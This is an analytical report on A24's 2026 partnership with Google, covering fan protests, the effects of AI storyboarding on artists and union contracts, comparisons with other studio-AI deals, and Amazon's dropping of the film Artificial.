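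A24's reply to the objection about jobs was weaker. The petition's author argued that AI would undermine the employment of human artists "even when used for things like storyboarding", which is the one use A24 Labs is known to be developing. Schube cites a survey of 300 people in the entertainment industry, published two years earlier, in which three-quarters said AI had supported cutting, reducing or consolidating jobs at their companies. Shin promised nothing about employment. The fuller version of the statement in No Film School describes the work as "helping pain points in workflows behind the scenes". This is unlikely to reassure the people who work there, because a producer's pain point might be the two weeks spent waiting for drawings that an artist is paid to make.

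Other critics objected that A24 was, in No Film School's summary, giving "a prestigious stamp of approval" to models trained on the work of thousands of independent artists without their permission. Shin's assurance that A24 has no plans to turn its existing films into generative tools doesn't address this, because it covers only A24's films and the critics were objecting to the use of other people's work. The reported exclusion of A24's library may even strengthen their case, because A24 could refuse to hand over its films while people who upload videos to YouTube cannot opt out of Google's training. A24 has not publicly asked DeepMind to use only licensed material for the partnership's tools, or explained why that would be unnecessary.

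The petition's author also blamed AI for "the continued growth of data centers", and Shin did not respond to this in published remarks. The objection is weak as a claim about this deal, because a storyboard tool for one studio would use a negligible share of Google's computers, and Google was already spending tens of billions of dollars a quarter on data centres and equipment. Generating video takes much more computing than generating still images, so the amount would depend on what the partnership builds, but it would probably still be small for Google. The objection makes more sense if it is about endorsement. If A24's involvement makes generative video respectable among filmmakers and audiences, demand could grow well beyond A24's own productions, though nobody can yet estimate by how much.

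### Was the anger misplaced?

Writing on 1 July, Dotan called the announcement "fairly innocuous" and the purists' pushback "understandable but misplaced". Teddy Kim, a screenwriter and start-up founder who wrote the film column in Sundberg and Kim's newsletter, was surprised by the strength of the reaction, since Disney and Netflix had already made comparable deals. Kim thinks the reaction was strong because A24's keenest fans belong to the group most hostile to AI, which they see as a threat to artists and the creative process.

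Some of the deal's defenders based their case on A24's intentions. Brian Welk of IndieWire, quoted by Boardroom, argued that if A24 could help shape the technology for the people it works with and get early access to it, "all the better for it". The public terms don't show how much influence A24 will have. nss magazine said more confidently that A24 was helping to build "bespoke tools" and was not buying "ready-made black boxes". A24 may well be doing that, but it hasn't shown any tools, and software made for one studio's workflow can still depend on a general model that the studio's artists cannot inspect.

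Salon's writer was less sympathetic to everyone involved, arguing that fans had confused a production and distribution company with the art it finances, and that even independent studios will put profits before their customers' wishes. The writer had learned this from Miramax, the studio behind many favourite films of the writer's youth, which is now closely associated with Harvey Weinstein. The advice about trusting companies is sound, but it is an incomplete defence of A24, because the studio encouraged the confusion and made money from it. Customers who have paid for a membership can reasonably complain when the company stops acting like the one they joined.

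Critics of the protest are right that many posts went beyond the known facts. The announcement did not commit A24 to releasing AI-generated films, and the $75 million investment did not end the studio. But fans could object without believing otherwise. Someone who thinks Google trained its models unfairly can oppose any partnership that helps improve them, however carefully A24 uses the results. More information about the tools would address some objections, but not that one.

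### Did the protest damage A24?

No public figures show how many people left AAA24, and the number would mean little without the usual cancellation rate. If, for illustration, the scheme had 100,000 members and 3% cancelled in an ordinary month, 3,000 people would leave without any controversy, enough to fill a forum with screenshots of cancellations. A24 has the records needed to measure the protest but has not released them. It would have to compare cancellations in late June and July with those in earlier months, and exclude people who joined for *Backrooms* and left after seeing it.

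Ticket sales are also hard to interpret. *Backrooms* took roughly another $100 million worldwide between the announcement and mid-November, so many people clearly still went to see it despite the protest, but a horror film with a huge general audience is a poor test of how A24's most devoted fans feel. Their absence would hurt a small drama much more. But several of A24's smaller releases had already disappointed before the deal, so a weak autumn opening would not by itself be evidence of a boycott.

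A second dispute also makes it harder to isolate the effect of the Google deal, because fans who gave up on A24 in July might have been angry about either dispute or both. That month, independent artists and game developers said that their *Backrooms* merchandise and games had received copyright complaints, and one artist blamed A24. At least one of the works drew on wallpaper from the internet legend that predates the film. Gizmodo's *‘Backrooms’ Almost Got Trapped In Copyright Hell* describes the episode as one that nearly damaged the film's goodwill and A24's "current creative partnership" with Parsons.

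That phrase also suggests that Parsons was still working with A24 in July. Reports of the protest name no director, writer or actor who has left the studio over the deal. It is too early to conclude that none will, because films take years to develop, directors have contracts to finish, and someone who quietly takes a script elsewhere has no reason to announce it. The 2025 prediction that AI would drive away A24's best talent will be better tested as directors with several offers choose where to make their next films.

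A24's higher valuation in December doesn't resolve the dispute, because it was based on the profits investors expected, and a studio can become more valuable while losing some of its original admirers.

Online posts cannot show how A24's wider audience feels. Furious people are far more likely to post than indifferent people, and popular posts reach readers who might otherwise never have heard of the deal. In A24's own survey, more than half of all moviegoers counted as fans, a far larger group than the members of its Reddit forum. A poll would have to ask a representative sample of these fans whether they knew about the partnership, whether they objected, and whether they had changed what they paid to see. It would also need to report AAA24 members' answers separately, since they are few but spend more on the studio than most people do.

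## What would AI storyboarding mean for storyboard artists?

Storyboard artists could lose work because of A24's plans, since the one application reporters have identified at A24 Labs is storyboarding. Their unions have already agreed to let producers use generative AI in exchange for some limits. Those limits do little to protect artists if a director generates the storyboards alone and the production never hires one.

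### Who draws storyboards?

In live action, most storyboard artists are freelancers. A production typically hires one for a few weeks before filming, often only for the stunts, effects and action scenes where a mistake would be expensive. Some directors draw their own storyboards, and many small films have none.

In Los Angeles, storyboard artists belong to the Art Directors Guild, a local branch of IATSE, the union that represents most American film crews. The guild has nearly 3,000 members (Piwoński, 2026, *Martin Scorsese pod ostrzałem po słowach o AI*), but that includes illustrators, set designers and other art department workers. In New York, United Scenic Artists' *Motion Picture Production Agreement with Major Producers* makes the art director responsible for "continuity sketches", an older name for storyboards, and gives storyboard artists no job category or pay rate of their own.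 A24 is based in New York, but the contract applies to films shot in and around the city, wherever the studio is based.

Union contracts set minimum pay, and experienced artists can negotiate more. The minimums in IATSE's main Hollywood agreement were due to rise by 7%, 4% and 3.5% in the three years from August 2024, or about 15% in all (IATSE, 2024). Costume illustrators offer a rough comparison for storyboard artists' pay. The illustrators' minimum is between $2,181 and $2,257 a week on one scale in a Costume Designers Guild (2025) rate chart.

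At the higher rate, six weeks of drawing would cost about $13,500, before pension and health contributions. That is 0.14% of the budget of a $10 million film like *Backrooms*, but 13.5% of a $100,000 budget. A very small production therefore has a strong reason not to hire an artist, while a studio would save little on wages that way.

Animation has its own IATSE branch, the Animation Guild, which represents around 5,000 people, according to Screen Daily. Storyboard artists in animation often stay on a project longer and do more of the storytelling than those in live action. Editors combine the artists' drawings with temporary voices to make a rough version of the film, which the studio may rework many times before the animators start.

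An unnamed artist interviewed in zhaocdblog1's *Reflections on Interviewing a Storyboard artist* expects AI to affect storyboard artists less than other animation workers, because the job requires judgement about pacing and psychology. "A storyboard is not just drawing; it is thinking," the artist said. This is only one person's opinion. The argument is also less reassuring for live action, where a director who has already worked out the shots may need help only with the drawing.

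### Martin Scorsese and the Art Directors Guild

AI storyboarding was already in dispute when A24 announced its deal. In early June 2026, Martin Scorsese became an adviser to Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes the FLUX image models. PetaPixel's *Director Martin Scorsese Joins AI Image Startup Black Forest Labs* (2026) noted that his enthusiasm for the technology seemed limited to storyboarding.

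Scorsese's main argument was about communication. In a statement published by Black Forest Labs, he said that in 70 years of drawing his own storyboards, he had always faced the problem of "how do you communicate what you see in your head" to the cast and crew. The company's promotional video shows him generating a detailed medieval street in seconds (Sances, 2026, *Scorsese Embraces AI Storyboarding But Guilds Call It ‘Betrayal’ of Human Craft*).

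Scorsese also argued that time costs money before filming and that FLUX had let him work faster without sacrificing quality or craft. In the video, he said the result would be "less wear and tear on the crew".

The Art Directors Guild condemned Scorsese on 9 June, thirteen days before the A24 announcement. TheWrap's *Martin Scorsese Slammed by Art Directors Guild for AI Support* (2026) quotes the guild's charge that he was "turning his back on the human artists" who had helped create his best-known films. The guild called the idea that AI could match its members' work "a betrayal of the collaborative nature of cinema". It also objected that such models learn from copyrighted work, "likely scraped from the internet" without permission or payment. According to Dark Horizons' *Art Directors Are Not Happy With Scorsese*, the statement also addressed Scorsese's question about communicating with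 a crew.

The guild's suspicion about the training data is reasonable. The founders of Black Forest Labs came from the team behind Stable Diffusion, an earlier image model trained on pictures collected from the web. That doesn't establish what FLUX was trained on, and the guild acknowledges the uncertainty by saying "likely".

The accusation that Scorsese abandoned his artists is harder to assess. If he draws his own storyboards, the tool first replaces his own drawing. But a detailed picture of a medieval street shows much more than a rough sketch, including architecture, materials and light that illustrators and production designers would normally work out. Scorsese said his production designer, art designer and cinematographer would build on the images. They might welcome the clarity, or they might find him already attached to a building that no one on the crew designed.

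Scorsese's manager, Rick Yorn, cofounded BroadLight Capital, the investment firm that introduced Scorsese to Black Forest Labs. BroadLight has invested in the company, which was last valued at $3.25 billion, according to *Мартін Скорсезе стає найновішим голосом для ШІ* (Сизов, 2026). This connection is a reason to be cautious about a demonstration in the company's own advertisement, though it doesn't make Scorsese's argument about communication wrong.

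The two sides have apparently not settled the dispute. Piwoński, citing Page Six, reports that Scorsese's team arranged a private call with Dina Lipton, the guild's president, but the talks stalled and a planned second meeting never happened. People close to the union said Scorsese's choice of storyboards as the example caused the most anger, because storyboard artists are among the workers who most fear being replaced by generative AI.

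### What do the union contracts allow?

The IATSE Basic Agreement covers the Art Directors Guild and other Hollywood crew unions. IATSE negotiated it with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the major studios. Its AI article took effect on 4 August 2024 and lets producers require employees to use an AI system or work from its output. Employees can ask to discuss such a decision, but only if the production schedule allows it. Anyone assigned to write prompts or oversee the system remains covered by the union contract.

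The main protection against job losses is a clause that bars producers from requiring an employee to supply prompts in a way that displaces another covered employee. If a film employs two storyboard artists, for example, the producer may not order one to generate panels with AI so that the other can be dismissed. Ivy Kagan Bierman, a labour lawyer quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *How IATSE's AI Protections Are More Evolved Than the Other Guilds* (2024), praised IATSE for considering how one employee's use of AI could put another out of work.

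However, the clause appears to leave a large gap for storyboards. It restricts what a producer can require of an employee covered by the agreement, but A24's tools are meant for directors, who have a separate union. A director is therefore probably free under the clause to write the prompts, just as directors have always been free to draw their own storyboards.

Workers who lose their jobs to AI have some further protection. Variety reported that they are entitled to severance pay, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2024), which said IATSE's members had gained "essentially nothing" on AI. A letter attached to the Basic Agreement also extends older clauses on technological change to every Hollywood branch that lacked them. For example, a Sony Pictures Animation contract published by The Animation Guild (2026) says that if new technology displaces a worker who could be retrained for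 another available job, the employer must try to provide the training at its own expense.

These remedies work better for people with continuing jobs than for freelancers. An artist dismissed halfway through a film can point to the lost job. But if a director who would have hired an artist in 2025 doesn't call in 2027, the artist may never learn that the film existed and would struggle to prove displacement.

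The same letter lets producers test AI systems temporarily under working conditions without triggering the clauses on technological change. The exemption could matter for A24, which describes its work with DeepMind as research. If A24 tried a storyboard tool on a real film, it could argue this was a feasibility test, at least at first. That argument would weaken if the studio kept using the tool on later films.

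In animation, the producer must notify employees when a project will use generative AI, and employees can then ask for a consultation about alternatives, according to TheWrap's *Animation Guild Executive Board Defends Hollywood Deal Amid Frustrations From Committee Members*. Using AI does not affect an employee's pay or credit. But *3 Animation Guild Leaders to Vote Against New Contract* reports that artists cannot refuse to use AI or stop studios from training models on their work.

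| Issue | Live action: IATSE Basic Agreement | Animation: Animation Guild master agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Each company must discuss significant new AI systems at quarterly meetings, if the union requests them | Producers must tell employees if a project will use generative AI |
| Consultation | At the employee's request, if the schedule allows | At the employee's request, including on alternatives to AI |
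| Mandatory use | Allowed | Allowed |
| Displacement | No employee can be required to write prompts that displace a covered colleague | No minimum number of artists |

Mike Rianda, a member of the Animation Guild's negotiating committee, opposed the contract, writing that studios could replace workers with AI and "give you AI work to finish on any timeline". Notice and consultation do little to reduce the second risk. An artist could keep the job but spend it correcting AI-generated panels to a shorter deadline.

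The Animation Guild announced "significant wins for storyboard artists" in *Animation Guild and AMPTP Reach Tentative Agreement*, but only writers received staffing minimums. Members still approved the contract with 76.1% of the vote, according to Animation Magazine's *Animation Guild Members Ratify New Contract* (2024).

The unions can enforce the live-action terms only in limited ways. They can take a violation of the AI article to arbitration, but the arbitrator cannot prohibit or restrict the use of an AI system. The quarterly meetings may give them early warning of new tools, but only eight union representatives can attend, and each must sign a confidentiality agreement. A union official could therefore learn about a storyboard tool months before its release and be unable to tell the artists it might affect.

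These terms don't automatically apply to every A24 film. They bind employers that have signed the relevant contract, and independent films often have their own production companies, which sign for one film at a time. When A24 buys the distribution rights to a finished film, another company has already hired the crew. An artist would need to check who the employer is and which contracts it has signed.

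The unions will soon have a chance to ask for more. The animation agreement expires on 31 July 2027, according to GreenSlate's *The Animation Guild Local 839 Increases and Changes* (2026), and the Basic Agreement and the New York contract also end that year. A rule about when a production must hire a storyboard artist would probably help these artists more than another right to consultation. Producers would probably resist it because it would limit their choice of staff, even on films that have never used storyboards.

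### Has AI already reduced the work?

In late June 2026, almost 30 of 250 open positions at the major Hollywood studios, or about 12%, were related to AI, according to Los Angeles Times findings reported by Bahamonde (2026) in *La inteligencia artificial irrumpe en Hollywood mientras la industria la rechaza*. These vacancies show that studios want to hire for AI, but the count leaves out the jobs they have cut. It is also a poor measure of work for freelance storyboard artists, who usually find jobs through directors, production designers and other contacts.

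The survey of 300 people in the entertainment industry that Boardroom cited against the A24 deal offers more direct evidence of job losses, but it dates from before the current image models. It asked about cuts that had already happened and estimated that AI would adversely affect nearly 204,000 positions over three years, with concept artists and entry-level employees among the most exposed. The Animation Guild, which had an interest in the subject, helped commission the study. "Adversely affected" can include jobs that become worse or lose some of their tasks, so the estimate doesn't mean that 204,000 people would be out of work.

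Neither source counts storyboard artists separately or isolates the effect of AI. American film and television production had already shrunk for other reasons. Streaming services ordered fewer series after years of rapid growth, the 2023 strikes stopped much of the industry for months, and some productions moved abroad. A storyboard artist in 2026 may be out of work because of any of these changes, AI, or a combination.

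Separating the effect of AI from the effect of fewer productions requires both the number of productions and the amount of storyboard work on each. Suppose 100 films each hire an artist for six weeks, for a total of 600 weeks. Two years later, 80 films provide a total of 360 weeks. At six weeks per film, they would have provided 480, so the fall in production explains 120 of the lost weeks. The other 120 come from a drop to 4.5 weeks per film. AI might explain some of that drop, but so might smaller budgets or fewer action scenes.

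Researchers could better estimate AI's effect on storyboard work by comparing similar films made with and without AI storyboards. Payroll records would show how many weeks storyboard artists worked, and interviews could establish whether directors who used AI would otherwise have hired an artist. Without such a comparison, the claim that AI has already replaced a large share of storyboard work is plausible but unproven.

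### More storyboards or fewer artists?

In the best case, AI storyboards would be used mainly by directors who never hired an artist. A student with a $5,000 budget could show a cinematographer how a chase should look without taking paid work from an artist. Students and independent filmmakers use Filmustage's planning tools, which suggests there is demand at this end of the industry.

Whether A24's tool helps directors who don't have a storyboard artist depends on who can use it. If it stays inside A24, its users will be directors with studio backing, many of whom could afford an artist. If Google turns it into a cheap public product, as it did with the technology from *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, it would help far more directors without an artist, but also producers who want to avoid hiring one.

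The worse outcome for artists is that productions stop hiring them. Large films have little reason to do this to save on wages, but they might do it for speed. A director who has a new idea at night could see ten versions by morning, while an artist might need until the afternoon to draw one. chapter41, an AI studio with an interest in selling such services, points out that many of the usual worries about generated images, such as resolution and consistency, matter less before filming. Audiences never see the storyboards, so replacing a storyboard artist is less risky for the finished film than replacing an effects artist.

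Productions will still need someone to notice when a generated panel shows an impossible camera position. Experienced storyboard artists are well placed to do this and can also suggest a better shot than the one the director asked for. Directors who value that second opinion will probably keep hiring them, especially for complicated scenes. Artists who mainly clean up directors' sketches are at greater risk of losing work.

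AI storyboarding may shorten many artists' jobs rather than eliminate them. If software halves the time each panel takes, a six-week job becomes a three-week job unless the director asks for twice as many panels. Some directors would ask for more because storyboarding quiet scenes would become affordable. But a producer could just as easily keep the number of panels the same and shorten the artist's contract.

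AI storyboarding could hurt beginners more than the overall numbers show. Small films often pay badly, but they give new artists credits and experience. A director with a $500,000 budget might once have hired a recent graduate for a week and may now use software instead. Established artists could stay busy on large productions for years while fewer newcomers learn the trade.

A24 could reduce these risks by designing the application for artists as well as directors, and by promising to keep hiring artists on films above a certain budget, but it has announced neither. Film credits will eventually provide a partial check, because productions often list their storyboard artists. If A24 credits fewer of them after the tools arrive than it did on earlier films of similar size and type, that would be evidence of replacement. Credits don't show how long each artist worked, however, so they would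 miss a shift to shorter contracts.

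## How does the deal compare with others between technology companies and studios?

A24's deal only partly resembles the Disney and Netflix deals that Teddy Kim compared it with. Disney planned to license its characters to an AI company, and Netflix bought an AI company. Lionsgate gave an AI company its films to train on, and OpenAI lent its technology to the producers of the animated feature *Critterz*. Google and A24 reportedly did none of these things.

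### Disney and OpenAI

In December 2025, Disney and OpenAI announced a three-year licence that would let users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, make short videos from written descriptions using more than 200 Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars characters. Disney+ would stream a selection of the videos. The licence excluded actors' faces and voices. Disney also planned to buy $1 billion of OpenAI's shares, receive warrants (rights to buy more later), and use OpenAI's models in its own products. *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* reports that OpenAI would pay Disney for the use of the characters, at an undisclosed rate, so each company would have paid the other.

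The agreement also barred OpenAI from training models on Disney's content, according to the radio station 92.9 The Wave. The system was still supposed to draw Mickey Mouse, which a model can do by copying him from reference pictures supplied at the moment of generation. It may also have learned what he looks like from the web long before. Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, told CNBC that only the first of the three years was exclusive, according to Storyboard18's *Disney–OpenAI partnership grants one year of exclusivity before opening doors to rivals* (2025).

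OpenAI's decision in March 2026 to close Sora ended the plan. Disney had said in its announcement that the two sides still had to negotiate final agreements and get their boards' approval, though some reports treated the $1 billion investment as complete. *Disney cancels $1 billion OpenAI partnership amid Sora shutdown plans* cites an Axios source who said no money changed hands and two people who told the Financial Times that the deal never got started. *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown*, published by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, also states that the companies never finalised the deal and adds that the closure reportedly surprised Disney. Traube, a lawyer at the firm, thinks OpenAI saw limited profit in Sora and wanted to concentrate on productivity tools.

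Disney soon found other partners for parts of the plan. In August, it arranged with TikTok to put fan-made shorts about its characters on Disney+ (Lang, 2026, *Disney And TikTok Partner On Fan-Made Shorts For Disney+*). In November, it turned to Adobe, Scott Belsky's former employer, for generative models tailored to Disney's properties (Manfredi, 2026, *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*).

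### Lionsgate and Runway

In September 2024, Lionsgate, the studio behind *John Wick* and *The Hunger Games*, gave Runway access to its films and series to train a custom model, a step A24 says it has no plans to take. StreamTV Insider's *Lionsgate inks deal with genAI startup Runway* puts the library at more than 20,000 titles and describes the deal as the first of its kind. One aim was to find more cost-efficient ways of making content, a sales pitch Belsky has criticised other AI developers for using.

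Runway and Lionsgate expanded their partnership on 11 June 2026, eleven days before Google and A24 made their announcement. Runway (2026) said that Lionsgate had taken an equity stake in it, so the studio owns part of the AI company, the reverse of the A24 deal. The size of the stake is undisclosed, and Lionsgate said it paid no cash, according to IIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers. Lionsgate may have been given the shares in exchange for access to its films or a promise of future business, but neither company has said what Runway received.

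Under the new agreement, Lionsgate and Runway will develop original stories and make short AI-generated series from Lionsgate's existing properties. The series will come first. TheWrap's *Lionsgate Takes Equity Stake in Runway, Will Mine IP for AI-Generated Shorts* noted that the companies did not name the franchises. Runway calls the arrangement a "preferred partnership". The term has no fixed legal meaning, but it suggests that Lionsgate may still use other companies' tools.

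Lionsgate already uses Runway's technology for previsualisation, storyboards and finished frames, according to the broadcasting trade body IBC. An AI storyboard tool would therefore not make A24 unusual among studios, but A24 has described using the technology only for planning.

### Netflix, InterPositive and INKubator

Netflix announced on 5 March 2026 that it had bought InterPositive, a company of about a dozen people founded four years earlier by the actor and director Ben Affleck. Its software works on footage a crew has already shot. It can adjust colours, add effects or reframe a shot, but it is not designed to create a film from scratch, according to Bloomberg's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026). Affleck became a senior adviser to Netflix.

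The widely quoted $600 million price for InterPositive was a maximum. Bloomberg's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the purchase, that Netflix had paid a smaller sum in cash and would pay more if InterPositive met certain targets. In July, *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck's AI Startup for $587 Million*, an item from the investor news service SentiSense, reported that a securities filing gave the cash price as $587 million. Both accounts could be right if only the last $13 million or so depended on the targets. The $587 million is nearly eight times what Google reportedly paid for its shares in A24, and comes to about $49 million for each InterPositive employee.

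Netflix got control for that price. The Next Web describes InterPositive's tools as exclusive to Netflix and trained on real footage, but doesn't specify whose. Netflix has since set up INKubator, an in-house animation studio built around AI and staffed with producers and engineers. INKubator is meant to make new work with AI, which goes much further than InterPositive's repairs to existing shots.

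The results are hard to trace because good repairs go unnoticed. In November 2026 the director David Fincher said that AI had synchronised dialogue takes and lip movements in the Netflix film *Cliff Booth*, according to a news summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media*. Some early viewers had already pointed out what they thought were signs of generative AI. InterPositive's tools alter existing footage, so Fincher may have used them, but the summary does not identify the software.

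### OpenAI and "Critterz"

Chad Nelson, a creative strategist at OpenAI, conceived the animated feature *Critterz*. Its producers planned to make it in nine months for less than $30 million and show it at the Cannes Film Festival in May 2026. A major animated feature typically costs $100 million to $200 million and takes three years, according to eNCA's *OpenAI backs AI-animated film for Cannes debut*.

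OpenAI supplied technology and computing power for *Critterz* but no money, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI-Backed ‘Critterz’ Targets Cannes 2026 With AI-Driven Animated Feature*. Federation Studios funded the film, and about 30 contributors were to share in the profits. People also did much of the creative work. Writers of *Paddington in Peru* wrote the script, professional actors voiced the characters, and artists drew sketches to guide OpenAI's models.

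Then OpenAI closed Sora. *Critterz* missed its Cannes premiere, and in May its producers were looking for a distributor and a new AI partner, according to Bloomberg's *AI Film ‘Critterz’ Looks for Tech Partner After OpenAI* (2026). They hoped to release the film in the first quarter of 2027. The Next Web's *Sora shutdown leaves Critterz at the Cannes market without its model* reports that a sales company screened some footage for international buyers at the market held alongside the festival. This is probably what the same site meant when it wrote in June that *Critterz* "was shown at Cannes".

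A release in early 2027 would be at least seven months late, but still quick for an animated feature. The producers can reasonably blame part of the delay on losing their video model. However, the film cannot support OpenAI's argument that AI makes animation faster and cheaper until it is finished.

### How A24's deal differs

| Deal | Who paid whom | Whose material trains the model | Who controls the tool | Exclusive? | Produced by early December 2026 |
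|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and A24 | Google bought about $75 million of A24's shares | Google's existing training data; A24's library reportedly excluded | Undisclosed | No | No tool or film announced |
| Disney and OpenAI | Nobody; Disney had planned to invest $1 billion | OpenAI's existing data; training on Disney's content reportedly banned | OpenAI | For the first of three years | Nothing; OpenAI closed Sora |
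| Lionsgate and Runway | Lionsgate received Runway shares without paying cash | Lionsgate's library, for the custom model | Runway supplies it; Lionsgate's rights are unclear | "Preferred", which probably means no | Short series announced, without titles |
| Netflix and InterPositive | Netflix paid about $587 million in cash | Real footage from unnamed sources | Netflix | Yes | Working tools; no film publicly confirmed |
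| OpenAI and *Critterz* | OpenAI gave technology and computing, no money | OpenAI's existing data; artists' sketches guide the pictures | OpenAI | None reported | An unfinished film, with footage shown to buyers |

Disney and the *Critterz* producers both lost their plans when OpenAI shut down a model they had no power to keep running. A24 may be in a similar position. If Google withdrew or replaced the model behind the storyboard tool, the nonexclusive agreement would let A24 take its shot lists, drawings and reference photographs to another supplier, but A24 could probably not take a fine-tuned version of Veo. The contract may guarantee access for some period, but no such term is public, and Google's ownership of A24 shares does not oblige it to maintain any software.

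Netflix avoided this problem by buying all of InterPositive, but few independent studios could afford such a deal. The purchase cost nearly three times the reported budget of *Elden Ring*, A24's most expensive film. A24 Labs has more people than InterPositive had, so A24 could in principle write its own storyboard software and rent whichever image model suited it best. A24 would then keep the work specific to it, such as the shot-planning rules and the interface, even if it had to change the underlying model.

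A24 has withheld more from Google than Lionsgate did from Runway. The resulting tool may be less specialised, because a model trained on A24's films could imitate their lighting and framing more easily than one that has to learn a director's taste from a few reference pictures. This probably matters little for storyboards, since a director planning a new film wants help with that film, and a tool that made every shot look more like *Midsommar* would get in the way.

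The deals also differ in which side gets a stake in the other. Disney would have gained from OpenAI's growth, and Lionsgate will gain from Runway's, including its sales to rival studios. A24 has no reported share in what Google earns from filmmaking tools. If its artists' criticism makes Veo much better, A24 will have better software to use, but Google will keep the revenue from sales unless the unpublished contract provides for royalties. However, if Google bought new shares, A24 already has the $75 million, whereas Lionsgate's stake will be worth something only if Runway succeeds.

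### Suing some AI companies while dealing with others

Disney was fighting several AI companies when it announced its agreement with OpenAI. It had sued Midjourney, which makes an image generator, and MiniMax, a Chinese developer of video models. It had also sent cease-and-desist letters to Google and the chatbot company Character.AI. The letter to Google reportedly concerned Nano Banana, which allegedly produced pictures resembling copyrighted characters. My Mobile India's *Disney-OpenAI AI Partnership Is Exclusive for One Year* quotes Iger as saying that Disney goes after companies "that have not honoured our IP".

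Disney objects to AI companies using its characters without permission or payment, but is willing to license them on agreed terms. A licence can also help a copyright owner in court, because American judges deciding whether copying is fair use, and therefore legal without permission, consider whether it harms the market for the original work. A company's willingness to pay for a licence is some evidence that such a market exists. The OpenAI agreement would be fairly weak evidence, since the companies never completed it and it covered new pictures of Disney's characters, not training.

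Disney has since tried to hire the people behind Character.AI, though it evidently objected to what they had made. *Disney Budgets $180M For Staff From Bankrupt Character.AI* (Lang, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Disney was recruiting most of the company's staff and had set aside $180 million for them, having already hired the former chief executive.

The dispute with Google could affect A24, because Nano Banana is one of the models that could draw panels for A24's storyboard tool. A director might ask for a cheerful robot sidekick and get a design very close to a Disney character. A panel that stays in the production office would probably never cause a lawsuit. But storyboards guide the costume and effects departments, so the design could reach the finished film without anyone recognising its source. A24 would then be responsible for it, and no report says whether Google has agreed to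 cover the legal costs.

### Why did Amazon drop "Artificial"?

Three days before Google and A24 announced their deal, Amazon gave up Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial*, a $40 million drama about OpenAI, one of Amazon's business partners. The film covers the week in 2023 when OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then rehired him. Andrew Garfield plays Altman. Amazon's film studio, Amazon MGM, had developed the film, and filming began in late July 2025.

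On 27 February 2026, Amazon announced a cloud computing and investment agreement with OpenAI. Amazon would invest $15 billion at first and up to $35 billion more if OpenAI met conditions the companies did not specify, according to The Washington Times (2026). On 19 June, Amazon MGM said it would not release *Artificial*, which it had planned for early 2027.

Amazon's reason for dropping the film is disputed. Amazon said that the film would be "better served" by another studio. TheWrap reported that Amazon also denied that the film's subject or tone affected its decision. Other accounts contradict the denial. In *Amazon Meddles*, Siegler quotes a report by the newsletter Puck, whose source knew Amazon's reasoning and said that the film had turned out much darker than the script, and that Mike Hopkins, the head of Prime Video and Amazon MGM, decided to drop it after watching a cut. If that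 is right, tone did matter, though Hopkins could have disliked a darker film for commercial reasons as well as for OpenAI's sake.

TheWrap's *Amazon MGM Dumps a Sam Altman Biopic* quotes an unnamed agent who called it "undoubtable" that the OpenAI investment had influenced Amazon. The article doesn't suggest that the agent took part in the decision. The agent had also read the script and found it a "slog", which would be an ordinary reason for a studio to lose faith in a film.

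A commercial explanation is plausible for other reasons too. Amazon MGM had recently lost money on *Mercy*, *Crime 101* and *Masters of the Universe*, and may not have wanted to pay for another cinema release. Studios sometimes back away from finished films with harmless subjects. Apple abandoned a wide release for *Wolfs*, a comedy starring George Clooney and Brad Pitt, apparently because it expected poor ticket sales. But test audiences had liked *Artificial*, according to Variety, and Amazon had read early versions of the script. Amazon could also have kept the film and released it cheaply on Prime Video. Giving it away to another studio spared Amazon the cost and also removed its name from the film.

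The sums involved explain why people suspect the investment. A 0.27% fall in the value of a $15 billion holding would cost Amazon about $40 million, as much as the whole film. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, when bad publicity could most harm their price. Amazon therefore had a motive, but this doesn't prove that it acted on it. The OpenAI agreement probably played some part, given the timing and the lack of a convincing alternative explanation from Amazon. No document or named participant has confirmed this, and no report cited here claims that OpenAI asked Amazon to act. OpenAI did not respond to TheWrap's request for comment.

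Media owners have interfered with programmes before. Apple cancelled Jon Stewart's show when executives grew uncomfortable with his treatment of subjects such as China and AI, according to TheWrap. Guadagnino gave an older example on Italian television, according to *Luca Guadagnino Discusses AI After Amazon Drops ‘Artificial’*: in 2003, CBS dropped a drama about Ronald and Nancy Reagan after pressure from Republicans, and a smaller channel showed it instead.

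Neon, an independent distributor, similarly rescued *Artificial*, having acquired the worldwide rights from Amazon MGM by 1 July, according to *Luca Guadagnino's OpenAI and Sam Altman movie Artificial finds a new home*. The film premiered at the New York Film Festival on 5 October. The next day, Dellinger (2026), in *The Reviews Are In*, counted 12 reviews on Rotten Tomatoes, 92% of them favourable. Neon will open it in American cinemas on 25 December, as Welch (2026) confirmed on 30 November in *Neon Wishes ChatGPT a Happy Birthday Ahead of ‘Artificial’ Release*. British and Irish audiences can see it from 22 January 2027, according to Hibbs (2026), in *OpenAI CEO biopic Artificial from Luca Guadagnino confirms release date*.

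American audiences will therefore see *Artificial* slightly sooner than Amazon had planned, and with far more publicity. That outcome depended on a well-known director, famous actors and a nearly complete cut that other distributors could watch. A project that a studio rejects as a two-page outline has none of these advantages, and the public never learns it existed.

### Could Google influence which films A24 makes?

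Amazon owns its studio, so Hopkins could drop a $40 million film without asking outside shareholders. Google has only a small stake in A24, so it could drop one of A24's films only if its contract gave it special rights, and nobody has reported any.

The conflicts of interest would also differ. Amazon had invested in the company its film was about, and stood to lose money if the film damaged that company. A24 owns no part of Google, so it would not lose money on its investments by making a film that attacked Google. Google has already paid for its shares and cannot demand the money back if it dislikes a script. But A24 could lose DeepMind's help and any second investment.

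*Artificial* provides an early, inconclusive test, because A24 had a chance to buy it. Variety's *Netflix, A24 and Focus Pass on Guadagnino’s ‘Artificial,’ Mubi Circles*, citing unnamed sources, reported on Sunday 21 June, the day before the Google announcement, that A24 had seen the film and declined to buy it. But Google had little reason to protect Altman, whose company is one of its main competitors.

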